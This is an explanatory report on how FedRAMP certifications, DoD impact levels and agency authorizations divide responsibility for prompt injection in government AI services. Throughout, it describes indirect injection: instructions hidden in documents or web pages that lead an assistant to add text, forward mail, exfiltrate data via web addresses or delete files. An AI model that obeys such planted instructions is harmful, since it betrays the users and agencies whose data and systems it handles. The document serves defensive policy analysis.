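# Shared responsibility for prompt injection under FedRAMP and DoD cloud authorizations

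## How cloud authorization divides security work, and what prompt injection is

US federal agencies buy language models as cloud services, which the vendor runs on its own machines and the agency reaches over a network. Such a service goes through two reviews before it is used for government work. First, FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, reviews the vendor's product once for the whole government. The agency then reviews its own system, which includes the product as one part, and an official signs to accept the remaining risk. For Defense Department organizations, the department runs a further review between these two. The reviews also determine who must put each safeguard in place and who must test it.

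Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. The attack got its name in 2022. FedRAMP dates from 2011, so its division of security work developed around databases, websites and office software, and agencies now have to apply it to the newer attack.

### Federal security law and the authorization to operate

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA), in the U.S. Code's *Federal agency responsibilities* section, makes the head of each agency responsible for protecting its information and systems in proportion to the harm that a breach could do. This duty covers systems that a contractor runs on the agency's behalf, so the agency remains responsible when it rents a system. The agency must also test its controls at least once a year, and the tests must cover every system in its inventory.

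The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets the procedure for meeting this duty. An agency first rates each system low, moderate or high, by how much damage it would cause if the information leaked, was changed without permission or became unavailable. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* then gives a starting set of controls for each rating, which the agency adjusts to its circumstances. FedRAMP describes a control as a named safeguard that an organization has to implement, assess and maintain. The full catalog is NIST Special Publication 800-53, which groups the controls into families such as access control and incident response and gives each one a code. AU-4, for example, requires an organization to set aside enough storage for its audit records and includes a blank for how long the organization must keep them.

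Once a system's controls are in place and have been assessed, an authorizing official decides whether it may operate. NIST defines this person as a senior federal official with the authority to assume responsibility for running a system at an acceptable level of risk. The signed decision is the authorization to operate, or ATO. In the definition that NIST takes from Circular A-130, a policy of the White House budget office (OMB), the official authorizes the system to operate and explicitly accepts the risk, based on an agreed set of controls. An ATO records that a particular person judged the remaining risk tolerable, not that the system is safe. It applies to the whole system, including its users, data and connections.

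### Inherited, shared and system-specific controls

An agency that rents software cannot post its own guard at the vendor's data center, so it relies on the vendor's. In its glossary, NIST calls this arrangement *control inheritance*, in which a system receives protection from controls that another party develops, implements, assesses, authorizes and monitors.

The fifth revision of NIST's 800-53 catalog (NIST, 2020) describes three ways to implement a control. Many systems can inherit a common control. A system-specific control is the responsibility of that system's owner and authorizing official. A hybrid control is partly inherited and partly system-specific. For example, an agency might write one template for contingency plans and have each system owner tailor it. FedRAMP's documents usually call a hybrid control "shared" when the two parties are a provider and its customer.

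Which kind a control is depends on the system, not on the control's wording, so people have to work it out and write it down. NIST warns that a hybrid control introduces risk if the parties are unclear about who is responsible for which part. It also warns against assuming that two controls give the same protection because they carry the same code. For example, a vendor that keeps audit records for ninety days and an agency that needs them for a year can both cite AU-4.

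The provider records the division of security work in a customer responsibility matrix. The matrix that accompanied *Release of cloud.gov Pages Customer Responsibility Matrix (CRM)* (2022), for a government-run web publishing platform, marked each control as the responsibility of the platform, the customer or both. It also gave guidance on which controls a customer could inherit in full or in part.

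Esri publishes a responsibility matrix for the FedRAMP Moderate offering of ArcGIS Online, its mapping service. The matrix has no rows for physical and environmental protection, the control family that covers locks, guards and visitor records, because the customer inherits all of those controls. But user accounts take up a good part of the matrix. Under IA-5, which deals with passwords and other means of proving identity, the customer must issue them, refresh them, set their lifetimes and protect them from disclosure. Under IA-2(1), the customer must supply multifactor login through its own identity provider, which ArcGIS Online then accepts. If a former employee logs in with an account that nobody closed, the agency is responsible for having left it open.

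The provider and the customer share responsibility for many controls. The *Cloud.gov Shared Responsibility Model* covers a platform where agencies host their own applications. For SI-2 (fixing flaws), it assigns platform patches to the platform's staff and application updates to the customer. The platform's staff also update the operating system if the agency uses the platform's standard runtime, but an agency that uploads its own complete container is responsible for those updates. *Cloud Security*, a guide from the General Services Administration (GSA), gives the general rule that the split depends on the type of cloud service the agency buys.

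Testing is divided the same way. Under the control template that FedRAMP (2023) issued for its High level, an independent assessor tests the provider's part of any shared control. The agency implements, documents and tests whatever the customer is responsible for, and the provider is not required to have that part tested. FedRAMP no longer supplies such templates, but its 2026 guidance still holds agencies responsible for the controls they operate. This division leaves no gap as long as every important safeguard is assigned to the provider or the agency.

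### What FedRAMP certifies

FedRAMP exists so that agencies can reuse one assessment of a cloud service instead of each doing their own. According to FedRAMP's *Federal Agencies* page, both the law and White House policy require agencies to follow the program's processes.

An agency can reuse FedRAMP's work, but it still makes its own authorization decision. FedRAMP certifies the cloud service offering, meaning the product as the provider has packaged it. The agency's authorizing official accepts the risk of the agency's own use, including the data it puts in, the settings it picks and the integrations it switches on. FedRAMP tells agencies to authorize their own system, treating the offering as an external service inside it, and never to write an ATO for the offering alone. For a language model, that system is the whole application, which is the model service plus the agency's prompts, document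 retrieval, tools, permissions and connectors (links through which the model service reads from, or acts on, other systems). FedRAMP's minimum assessment scope rule sets the boundary of the certified offering.

According to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, far too many people inside and outside government took a "FedRAMP authorization" to mean a blanket acceptance of risk across all agencies. So FedRAMP changed its terms in the Consolidated Rules for 2026, which its *Propelling Change* (2026) announced on June 25. Authorizations became certifications, and classes replaced the Low, Moderate and High levels. FedRAMP's conversion table for vendors matches Class B to Low, Class C to Moderate and Class D to High. Class A is a new entry class for services just starting out.

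FedRAMP says that a class measures the depth, frequency and quality of the evidence a provider has agreed to supply, not how secure the product is. A vendor with an excellent security program may stop at Class B to keep its prices down. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026*, a law firm's summary for clients, nevertheless explains the classes as levels of security. The class also doesn't settle which agency systems may use the product. The agency still has to rate its own system first and then judge whether the service fits. FedRAMP considers Class C evidence adequate for most low-impact and moderate-impact systems, and for some high-impact ones if the agency adds compensating controls.

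Certifications also come in two types, Rev5 and the newer 20x. FedRAMP (2026) describes Rev5 as based mainly on documented plans and 20x as based mainly on measured outcomes. A Rev5 provider works through the controls of SP 800-53 one at a time, while a 20x provider must show measurements for a list of Key Security Indicators. Providers of both types record this information in a Security Decision Record, which replaces the system security plan. FedRAMP's *Security Decision Record* (2026) requires a Rev5 provider to summarize, for each control, whether and how it has implemented the control (including by inheritance from another cloud service) and how it checks that the control works. A 20x provider at Class B adds a summary of each metric over the past 30 days and, where the data exist, up to the past year. At Class C it adds the daily figures. Both types also require independent verification.

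Agencies will encounter both Rev5 and 20x certifications for the next few years. FedRAMP stops taking new Rev5 applications on June 11, 2027, and existing Rev5 certifications stay active until at least the end of 2028. At the June 2026 launch, the 20x route to Class D was still a pilot, and FedRAMP had been steering services that wanted Class D toward Rev5. A model service at Class D, the top class, will therefore most likely hold a Rev5 certification for now.

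### Defense Department impact levels

The Defense Department grades cloud services on its own scale of impact levels. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) evaluates a service and, if satisfied, grants it a provisional authorization at a given level. Google Cloud's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization* page, for instance, reports one at level 5. The organization that builds or runs a system on the service, which the department calls the mission owner, still needs an ATO for that system. DISA publishes the *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025) for vendors and the *Cloud Computing Mission Owner SRG Overview* (2025) for mission owners. The second guide covers, among other subjects, how to choose the right level for the data.

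The table is based on TrustAtlas' *DoD Impact Levels (IL4 / IL5 / IL6)*, an unofficial reference page. The IL4 examples come from Knox Systems' *What Is DoD Impact Level 4?* (2026), a vendor's explainer. Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is information that is not secret but that law or policy requires the government to protect.

| Level | Data the service may hold | What the level builds on |
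|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Information that is not CUI and needs little confidentiality | FedRAMP Moderate |
| IL4 | CUI, such as personnel files, acquisition data and export-controlled technical data | FedRAMP Moderate plus Defense Department requirements |
| IL5 | CUI of higher impact, and national security systems below Secret | FedRAMP High plus Defense Department requirements |
| IL6 | Classified information up to Secret | Separate infrastructure on the department's Secret network, with cleared staff |

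Outside the Defense Department, "impact level" means the low, moderate or high rating that an agency gives its own system. With a number attached (IL4, IL5), it always means the department's grade for a cloud service.

### Prompt injection

A language model works by continuing the text it is given. The application around the model assembles that text for each request. The developer's standing instructions usually come first, then the user's question, then any material needed to answer it, such as documents, search results or e-mail. The model processes all of this as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

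In a direct injection, the attacker is the user, who types the hostile instruction into the chat. In an indirect injection, the attacker plants the instruction in a web page, file or message that someone else's assistant will later read, and may never access the system themselves.

Suppose a contracts officer asks an assistant to summarize a report from an outside company. On page 31, in small gray type that the officer will probably never notice, someone at the company has asked any AI reading the report to end its summary by complimenting the page layout. If the summary includes the compliment, the injection has worked. Nobody had to break into a system. The officer and the assistant were both allowed to read the file, and it contained no malicious code. The result is harmless here because the request was trivial and the assistant can only write on the officer's screen. If the assistant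 were also connected to the officer's mailbox, an instruction to forward email could be planted in the same place.

SQL injection is a similar problem in older software. An attacker types database commands into a web form, and a careless program pastes them into its own query. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the form's contents to the database separately, so that the database never treats the contents as a command. A language model has no separate channel for data. Developers mark which parts of the text come from the developer, the user or a document, and they train models to give less weight to instructions in documents. But the markers are in the same sequence as everything else, and the model has only learned a tendency to follow them. Any token in the sequence can still affect what the model writes next, and nothing inside the model enforces a rule about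 which tokens count as instructions.

A filter that looked for commands would not solve the problem either, because ordinary documents contain many of them. A travel policy tells employees to attach their receipts, and an assistant summarizing the policy should report that sentence, not look for receipts. But a user who asks the assistant to fill in a form according to the notes on its last page does want it to follow those notes. Whether a sentence is data or an instruction therefore depends on the user's intention, which the model has to infer from text, some of which may come from the attacker. Better training and filtering improve the inference but do not make it certain.

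This makes the attack hard to assign in a responsibility matrix. The weakness is in the model, which the provider supplies, but the hostile text arrives through a connection that the agency chose to make, and the damage depends largely on permissions that the agency granted. Manral (2023) proposed an early division of such duties in *Generative AI*, a post on the blog of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. For applications that customers build on a hosted model, Manral made the provider responsible for securing the model and the customer responsible for securing the application. Manral gave each of them some control over prompts but did not specify how to divide it. The proposal binds no agency and does not mention injection, but it leaves the boundary between provider and customer vague at the point where an injection would cross it.

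Suppose the sentence on page 31 had been an instruction to do something worse, and the assistant had followed it. If the agency system had a valid ATO and the model service it was built on had a valid FedRAMP certification, whose control would have failed?

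## What a FedRAMP certification of a model service covers

Responsibility for a prompt injection depends partly on whether the safeguard that failed was inside the certified offering, because FedRAMP certifies nothing outside it. The provider sets the offering's boundary under FedRAMP's rules and documents it in the certification package, which agencies can read.

### Applying the scope test to a hosted model

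FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) requires a provider to include every information resource that is likely to handle federal customer data, or likely to affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the data that the service handles. Together, these resources make up the cloud service offering.

FedRAMP defines these terms broadly. Handling information means doing anything with it, including receiving, displaying or deleting it. "Likely" means a reasonable degree of probability in context. Information resources include servers, code, policies and employees. Federal customer data is whatever an agency or its authorized users upload, store or otherwise supply to the service. It excludes account information, telemetry and other metadata that the provider generates, though metadata still falls within the assessment if it meets the same test.

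Most of a hosted model clearly falls within the scope of a FedRAMP certification. The inference servers, which run the model, receive the agency's prompts and send back answers. The weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, determine how it processes each prompt. A safety filter that the provider runs on prompts or answers has to read them. FedRAMP doesn't name these parts, but they all fit its definitions.

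It is less clear whether the certification covers the computers that trained the model. They may never handle an agency's data, but training largely determines how readily a model follows a planted instruction, so it arguably affects the integrity of the data that the model later processes. FedRAMP's wording supports either including or excluding these computers, and the provider makes the initial decision.

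When a model is in scope, an assessor can check who has access to its weights and whether anyone has altered them. Neither check measures how the model responds to instructions embedded in a document it reads.

The provider must also document the information flows for everything in the offering. For a chat service, this would show a prompt going from the user's browser through a filter to the model, with a branch to a search tool if there is one. This document is a good place for an agency to start looking for the points where outside text joins the prompt, but FedRAMP does not require the provider to mark them. The rule covers where information goes, so the document may not show who wrote it, which an agency needs to know to assess the risk of injection.

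FedRAMP calls a resource that is not entirely inside the assessed scope a third-party information resource. A search index rented from another company would be an example. If such a resource meets the "likely to handle" test, the provider must document how it uses and configures the resource, why it needs it, and what mitigations and compensating controls reduce the risk to federal customer data. Since November 2, 2026, FedRAMP has shown these resources on a separate tab of each product's page in its Marketplace, the public catalog of certified services. The tab separates certified resources from uncertified ones.

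Connectors cross the boundary of the offering. If the provider runs the code that fetches a message from an agency's mailbox, that code handles federal customer data and belongs in the offering. The mailbox belongs to another system with its own authorization. An agency may also attach its own tool through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to other software. The provider's certification doesn't cover that tool because the provider did not package it. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*, custom MCP plug-ins do not transfer when a customer migrates from a commercial workspace to a FedRAMP one.

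A provider may describe uncertified parts in a supplement to its package, as long as it clearly separates them from the offering. FedRAMP gives security materials for an app as an example. An agency could therefore find a careful description of a component in the provider's file even though FedRAMP has not certified that component.

### Web search inside the boundary

Hostile text can reach a certified service even if the agency has connected nothing to it. Perplexity's service, for example, answers questions by searching the web. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the certification brings "live web search and source-cited answers within its certified environment."

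The search software is in scope because it handles users' questions, but anyone can write the pages it retrieves. Those pages are not federal customer data when they arrive, since no agency supplied them, and no provider could document every website as a third-party resource. For example, when an employee asks about a supplier, the service might retrieve a page that contains an instruction to praise that supplier. If the model follows the instruction, the whole injection takes place inside the certified offering, using only features that the provider built.

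OpenAI has taken a more cautious approach. Its FedRAMP version of ChatGPT searches offline, using web content that OpenAI has already indexed and cached. A cached page can still contain a planted instruction, but reading it sends no request to the attacker's server. This blocks one way of stealing data, which is to trick the model into putting the data in a web address and opening it. The attacker also can't show a reviewer one version of the page and the model another at search time.

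The drawback is that results can be out of date. When current information is essential, OpenAI advises users to review the source separately and then upload or paste the relevant material, following their organization's policies. The same outside text then enters through the user, and it becomes federal customer data under FedRAMP's definition because an authorized user supplied it.

### Software on agency computers, and uses outside FedRAMP

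FedRAMP excludes software that a provider delivers separately for installation on agency systems, unless the provider and agency operate it under a shared responsibility model. FedRAMP says the excluded software typically includes agents, application clients and mobile apps that the provider does not fully manage. "Agent" here has its older meaning of a small program that runs on a customer's machine, such as a monitoring tool, but the description also fits many AI agents.

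A command-line coding agent, for example, uses a model that runs on the provider's servers, which are in scope. A program on the employee's computer reads files, sends them to the model and carries out the commands it returns. If an injection in one of those files makes the agent delete a folder, the deletion happens on the agency's machine, through software that the exclusion probably covers.

A provider can still exert control over the part of a product that customers install. In October 2026 OpenAI supported the command-line version of Codex for FedRAMP customers only if they installed one exact release, used an unmodified configuration file that OpenAI supplied, and sent all requests to OpenAI's government address. These conditions limit what the program can do, but an agency still has to check the certification package to find out whether the program is part of the certified offering.

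Some uses of AI are outside the scope of FedRAMP. The agency decides which ones, and FedRAMP stresses that the decision depends on the use, not the product. For example, a public chatbot is out of scope if employees give it only public or non-sensitive information. A coding assistant is in scope when used on a tightly controlled private repository, but not when used on an entirely public one.

The coding example sorts uses sensibly by what they might disclose, but it works less well for prompt injection. Strangers can often propose changes to public code, so a public repository is a convenient place to plant an instruction. The assistant that reads it may be running on a laptop that holds much more than public code. In this example, FedRAMP considers only whether the code and queries are sensitive, so the agency would have to consider the laptop in its own authorization.

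The application an agency assembles will usually be out of scope too. FedRAMP excludes systems that serve a single agency's operations, run on cloud infrastructure, and are not offered as a shared service or run under a shared responsibility model. It also excludes independent software that a customer installs in its own space on a cloud, although the cloud itself stays in scope. ChatGPT Gov appears to be such software, since OpenAI describes it as a front-end application that customers install and manage in their own Microsoft Azure environment. An agency that chooses it for more control also takes on more of the security work.

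### What the 20x indicators measure

FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) lists 46 indicators in ten groups. Most cover routine cloud operations, such as backups, passwords, encryption keys and staff training, but a few are relevant to prompt injection.

The two requirements that come closest to addressing prompt injection are on least privilege, meaning an account should have only the access it needs. One requires the provider to ensure that each user or device can reach only the necessary resources. The other extends this to non-user accounts and services, which would include an account that an assistant runs under. If that account can't send mail, an injected instruction to forward the officer's messages will fail. But the provider demonstrates least privilege for its own offering, and the agency grants most of the permissions in the assembled application. Some access is also unavoidable.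 An assistant that summarizes email has to read it, and an injection can misuse that access without exceeding it.

Another indicator requires the provider to keep checking that its machines have a minimal attack surface, and to limit how far an intruder could move between them. FedRAMP maps this indicator, and those on network traffic and secure software development, to SI-10, the NIST control for input validation. Input validation normally means checking that input has the expected form, such as a date in a date field. This works poorly for a language model because any sentence is valid input. A provider could check file types, sizes and character encodings and still let the sentence on page 31 through.

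The logging indicators would help after an attack. The provider must keep a list of the events it records, review its logs, and store them centrally where intruders can't easily alter them. Good logs could show which document an assistant opened and what it did next. However, the indicators do not specifically require the provider to record prompts or retrieved text.

None of the 46 indicators measures how the model behaves or requires anyone to give it hostile text and record the result, so in principle a service could satisfy them all with a model that followed every planted instruction it read. A provider could still choose to run injection tests as part of its automated testing of changes, or learn of a weakness through its vulnerability disclosure program, both of which are among the indicators.

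A Class C provider must repeatedly validate each indicator with at least two automated methods, according to EconoTimes' *FedRAMP Lists Perplexity’s Platform as Class C Certified* (2026). Perplexity's assessor, 360 Advanced, said that it examined the indicators within the minimum assessment scope, the automated methods and the machine-readable evidence. This is good evidence about how Perplexity runs its cloud, but even frequent validation doesn't show what the model does with a hostile web page unless Perplexity chose to add such a test.

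### What the Class D baseline adds

The Rev5 route to Class D, the old High level, comes closer. FedRAMP (2026) requires a provider at this class to address several hundred NIST controls and control enhancements in its Security Decision Record, including access enforcement (AC-3), information flow enforcement (AC-4), least privilege (AC-6), system monitoring (SI-4) and input validation (SI-10). Two of the enhancements, SC-7(10) on preventing exfiltration and SI-4(18) on analyzing traffic for covert exfiltration, could limit the damage from an injection that tries to send data out, at least where the data would leave through the provider's network.

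The baseline also requires adversarial testing. CA-8 requires penetration testing, in which testers try to break into the system, and CA-8(2) adds red team exercises, which simulate an attack on the organization more fully. SA-11(2) requires threat modeling and vulnerability analysis during development. A red team familiar with language models could plant instructions in documents and see how the service responds. By contrast, FedRAMP maps none of the 46 indicators for 20x to CA-8.

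But the baseline lists the exercise without requiring it to include a model. NIST's catalog is older than the term "prompt injection", and a team could complete a respectable exercise by attacking only the login system and the network. Two services at Class D might therefore have had very different testing. An agency would need to read the test plan and findings to learn whether the model was tested, since the class alone doesn't show it.

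### Which model services hold a certification

Pilot and full 20x certifications are easy to confuse. Providers earned pilot certifications before the Consolidated Rules for 2026 came out, and FedRAMP did not begin labeling them on the Marketplace until October 21, 2026. The table shows each service's status as of the latest date available.

| Model service | Certification | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform | Full 20x, Class C | October 28, 2026 |
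| ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform (OpenAI) | 20x pilot, Class C | November 2026 |
| Gemini for Government (Google) | 20x pilot, Class B | November 3, 2026 |
| Anthropic's own application | None yet; Anthropic has started the process | November 3, 2026 |
| Additional models on Amazon Bedrock, in AWS GovCloud | Available for work that requires FedRAMP High (Class D) | June 2026 |

Will reported that Perplexity was the first company to earn a full Class C certification under 20x. Earlier in the year, the service's FedRAMP Marketplace entry, *Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform*, showed Class B with a status date of February 1. To move up a class, a provider has to apply for a new certification, not just add evidence, and meet all the requirements of the higher class in advance.

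FedRAMP's entry for ChatGPT gives its status as certified as of January 9, 2026, though OpenAI (2026) announced the Moderate authorization on April 27. The entry lists only one agency authorization, which probably understates how many agencies use the product, because FedRAMP has acknowledged that pilot services are widely used across government and that it lacks the data to show this on the Marketplace.

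ChatGPT had also joined a priority track for AI services in September 2025. To qualify, a service must offer features such as single sign-on and role-based access control, keep customer data separate, and show either demand from at least five large agencies or a recommendation from the council of federal chief information officers. It must also be available through a GSA purchasing schedule and able to meet the 20x requirements within two months. None of these criteria concerns prompt injection or the model's behavior.

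As of November 3, there were no 20x certifications at Class D and no full ones at Class B. FedRAMP was still working out how to run a Class D pilot and had published proposed requirements for cloud-hosted services on October 15. Model services at High therefore remain on Rev5, generally inside a large government cloud.

AWS (2026) announced in June that agencies with FedRAMP High requirements could use additional models on Bedrock, its hosted-model service, in the GovCloud regions. OpenAI directs agencies with more sensitive work to its models in GovCloud, or to ChatGPT Gov on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI. Microsoft and Google also sell models inside larger clouds. In each case, the agency should check that the cloud's certification includes the particular model service. This became easier on November 10, when Marketplace pages began to show a description and availability date for each certified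 service in an offering.

### When the provider changes the model

A certification remains in effect after the provider replaces the model that was assessed. FedRAMP used to approve significant changes in advance, but it now mostly relies on notification. FedRAMP (2026) said in February that this shift would lower the burden on agencies and let the government use new capabilities without undue delay, but that providers still need strict change management. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sets different deadlines for three types of change.

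| Type of change | Notice to agencies | FedRAMP's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | None | Patches, performance tuning, normal code fixes |
| Adaptive | Within 10 business days after the provider finishes | Adding models to an approved AI service without exposing federal customer data to new services |
| Transformative | At least 30 and again at least 10 business days before the start, then within 5 business days of finishing and of completing verification | A new AI capability that affects federal customer data in a different way, such as a new third-party service or training on that data |

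A change that would move the whole offering to another class falls outside this system and needs a new assessment.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is a good test of the rules. In April, the newest model in OpenAI's FedRAMP environment was GPT-5.5. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reported on August 4 that agencies could use the GPT-5.6 models through ChatGPT Enterprise, which was already authorized. Weeks earlier, one of the models had played a part in an autonomous digital attack.

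The release closely matches FedRAMP's example of an adaptive change. If OpenAI classified it that way, agencies could have been using the new model for two weeks before OpenAI had to notify them. The notice must summarize any new risks the provider has identified and include a plan for verifying the affected indicators or controls. But no indicator covers the model's resistance to injection, so a provider could verify everything in the plan without measuring whether that resistance had changed.

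Some new models could arguably count as transformative changes. One of FedRAMP's tests for that type is whether the change alters the service's risk profile, and a much more capable model might. But the provider chooses the classification, and it must explain its choice in the notice and keep records that FedRAMP can request. FedRAMP may require advance approval only as a condition of a formal corrective action plan or another agreement.

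The case for quick notification is reasonable, since a newer model may well resist injection better than the one it replaces, and a long approval process would keep agencies on the weaker one. But an agency's own tests go out of date when the model changes. If an agency tested its assistant with planted instructions on GPT-5.5 in June, the results would be weak evidence about GPT-5.6, and the agency might not be able to stay on GPT-5.5 for long. According to OpenAI's October help page, legacy models were not available in the FedRAMP service.

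A provider may give no notice of smaller changes. If it revised the standing instructions it gives the model or adjusted its injection filter, it could plausibly call this a normal fix within its development cycle. Either change could make the model easier or harder to attack.

New features probably matter more than new models, because they determine what an injected instruction can do. In October, OpenAI offered FedRAMP customers chat in the browser and the restricted command-line tool, with the desktop app in limited release. By late November, it listed a desktop version with a work mode, automations, skills and native plug-ins. An assistant that could only write on the officer's screen in October might have had other ways to act by December. A plug-in that sent federal customer data to a new outside service would match FedRAMP's example of a transformative change. An automation that ran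 entirely within OpenAI's service might not match it, even though it could let the model work unsupervised.

Agencies also receive a quarterly report from each provider. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the report must include lists of transformative changes and accepted vulnerabilities, along with updated security recommendations for using the service. Adaptive changes have no list of their own, so an agency that wants to know when its model changed should read the individual notices, which the provider must keep available for 12 months.

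### Transition dates

The Consolidated Rules become mandatory on January 1, 2027, according to FedRAMP's *Important Deadlines*. From that date, FedRAMP will request corrective action for any active 20x certification that doesn't follow them, including pilot certifications such as ChatGPT's. Existing Rev5 certifications must adopt the rules by the same date, but some requirements have grace periods. A Rev5 provider has until its first independent assessment that starts after January 1 to apply the new scope rule, and until June 1, 2027 to move to the new process for significant changes. All grace periods end by February 1, 2028.

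During 2027, two providers that sell the same model on Rev5 clouds may still have drawn their boundaries under different scope rules. An agency comparing the clouds should check which rule each provider used.

The cutoff for new Rev5 applications is June 11, 2027. FedRAMP's *What milestone must be reached by June 2027* requires a provider's complete package to be in active review by then, in most cases with a signed agency ATO. A model vendor that wants its own certification at High therefore has about six months left to use Rev5. After that, it will need a 20x route to Class D, which FedRAMP has not yet opened.

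## What a Defense Department impact level adds and leaves to the mission owner

The Defense Department accepts a FedRAMP Moderate or High assessment of a cloud service without further review or a written provisional authorization only at IL2, the least sensitive level. From IL4 up, the service needs a provisional authorization, which DISA describes as a partial acceptance of risk. At every level, the mission owner's system also needs its own ATO, in which an authorizing official accepts the remaining risk.

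DISA sets the rules in two guides, one for vendors and one for mission owners, both dated January 30, 2025. They replaced a single older guide, according to *What are the 2024 DoD Cloud Computing Security Requirements (SRG)* (2024), a web page from the assessment firm Schellman. New releases take effect as soon as DISA publishes them, so a mission owner should check for a newer release before relying on the details. DISA wrote both guides before FedRAMP introduced its 2026 classes, and it isn't clear how DISA will weigh evidence from a 20x certification.

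### How DISA grants a provisional authorization

A Defense Department organization must first sponsor the service. DISA reuses the documents and test results that the vendor has given FedRAMP. A FedRAMP-accredited independent assessor tests the department's additional requirements, often at the same time as FedRAMP's own. DISA's staff validate the assessor's report and write an overall risk determination. DISA's authorizing official then decides whether to authorize the service on behalf of the department's chief information officer.

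DISA looks more carefully at evidence from a civilian agency's ATO, because that agency may have accepted risks that the department shouldn't. If a service has no FedRAMP evidence, a Defense organization can pay for a full assessment, but it must show that only this service meets its need.

The authorization covers one offering, not the company that sells it. A model vendor that runs its application on another company's IL5-authorized cloud inherits the cloud's compliance, but DISA still has to assess the application.

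Reusing evidence saves a lot of work, but it also carries forward the first assessor's omissions. If nobody tested the model with planted instructions for FedRAMP, DISA's review will include such a test only if the department's own requirements call for one.

### What each level adds

The table covers the conditions that DISA places on where a service runs, who runs it and how people reach it.

| Condition | IL4 | IL5 | IL6 |
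|---|---|---|---|
| Other customers | Any type of cloud, with strong virtual separation | Clouds reserved for the federal government or the department | Dedicated infrastructure, closed to everything but Secret work |
| Administrators | U.S. citizens, nationals or other U.S. persons | Same as IL4 | Same, with security clearances |
| Network | Most Defense users connect through the department's own boundary | Same as IL4 | The Secret network or approved private circuits |
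| Location | Under U.S. jurisdiction | Under U.S. jurisdiction | Facilities approved for classified work |

The vendor guide is inconsistent about IL5. One passage accepts logical separation, in which software keeps customers apart on shared hardware, but another requires physical separation from any customer outside the federal government. DISA has marked the second passage as under review with the National Security Agency, so a vendor planning an IL5 service would need to ask which passage applies.

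DISA also considers how much a service depends on the internet. The service has to keep working if the department cuts off internet access during a conflict or an attack, and its own internet connection must not give outsiders a back door into the department's unclassified network.

The levels also add security controls. DISA's guide for mission owners lists about two dozen beyond FedRAMP's, though not all apply at every level. For example, after three failed logins, a privileged user stays locked out until an administrator intervenes. Others deal with maintenance staff, encryption keys and the location of data, but none of the added controls concerns what a model does with the text it reads.

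The closest control to prompt injection is SC-18, which covers mobile code, meaning programs that arrive from elsewhere and run on the recipient's machine, such as a script in a web page. An injection also arrives from elsewhere and changes what the recipient's software does. But it is ordinary prose, so an assessor applying a control designed for scripts has no reason to look for it.

IL5 and IL6 build on FedRAMP High, so they include its penetration tests and red team exercises. But a team can complete these exercises without attacking the model.

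### What the mission owner does before its ATO

For finished software, such as a chat assistant, DISA makes the vendor responsible for security from the hardware up through the application. The mission owner is responsible for its data, its user accounts and the settings it controls. If the mission owner builds its own application on a vendor's platform, it is responsible for that application too. A mission owner that calls a hosted model from its own program therefore has much more to secure than one that buys a chat assistant built on the same model.

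Before the ATO, the mission owner has to:

- decide how sensitive its information is, and choose a service authorized at a matching level
- write a business case, and read the FedRAMP and DISA packages to learn what risk it will inherit
- register the service's network traffic, add it to the department's allowlist and get approval to connect
- arrange for a certified cybersecurity team to monitor and defend the system, and make sure that team can get the logs it needs
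- encrypt stored data with keys that it controls, or analyze the risk if the service doesn't support this
- implement its part of every shared control

These steps would give a mission owner a good picture of its network connections but wouldn't necessarily show which of its documents outsiders wrote.

The contract is the mission owner's best chance to ask the vendor for more security controls. DISA requires a written agreement that divides the security duties, and it lets the mission owner add any control from NIST's catalog. DISA also suggests some controls for the contract, such as AC-16, which requires security labels on information. A label could record that a passage came from outside the department, but the application would still have to act on the label.

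DISA warns that it doesn't assess all of these contract controls for the provisional authorization, so the mission owner has to check them itself. A clause requiring the vendor to test for prompt injection would be useful, but someone in the government would need to read the results.

### What authorizing officials can reuse

Defense officials use *reciprocity* to mean relying on another official's security evidence instead of repeating the work. Organizations across the department can rely on a provisional authorization signed by DISA's official, but an ATO signed by an official of one component, such as the Army, lets only that component use the service.

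The department's chief information officer and DISA can designate a commercial service as an enterprise service. If the service passes its assessment, it gets an enterprise ATO that any component can use. For finished software, this means each mission owner doesn't have to write its own ATO.

Even under reciprocity, a new use of a model may need new evidence. Suppose the Navy tests an assistant that reads only the Navy's maintenance manuals, and an Army depot wants the same assistant to read suppliers' email. The Army official can reuse the Navy's evidence about logins, encryption and the model itself. But the Navy's tests provide little evidence about attacks by a hostile supplier, because no supplier could write to the Navy's assistant. The department's guidance on AI takes the same general position, that officials should review existing evidence against the requirements of the new use.

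### The AI tailoring guide

The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) is meant for any AI system the department uses. Tailoring means adjusting a standard set of controls to suit a particular system. The guide lists "injection attacks" among the threats to both the infrastructure used to develop models and systems in use, but it never mentions prompt injection or explains how it differs from older kinds of injection attack.

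The guide takes its threats from ATLAS, a public catalog of attacks on AI maintained by the MITRE Corporation. ATLAS describes prompt injection, but a security team that works only from the guide's tables could easily take "injection" to mean database injection.

For systems in use, the tables recommend some relevant controls, including least privilege (AC-6), input validation (SI-10), output filtering (SI-15) and tainting (SI-20), which means planting marked data so that an organization can tell if someone has taken it. Output filtering might catch an answer that contains a suspicious web address, and tainting might reveal a leak afterward. But the tables give only codes and names and don't explain how to validate an input such as a 40-page report.

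The guide lists penetration testing (CA-8) in its table for developing AI but not in its table for using it. A mission owner that rents a finished model does no development, so it could apply every control in the usage table without ever testing its assistant against attacks. Elsewhere the guide calls for testing AI in a realistic, contested environment, which a careful mission owner could read as covering prompt injection.

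The guide tells Defense organizations to hold suppliers to the same security standards as the organization using the system, and to write those standards into contracts. It doesn't divide responsibility for prompt injection between the supplier and that organization.

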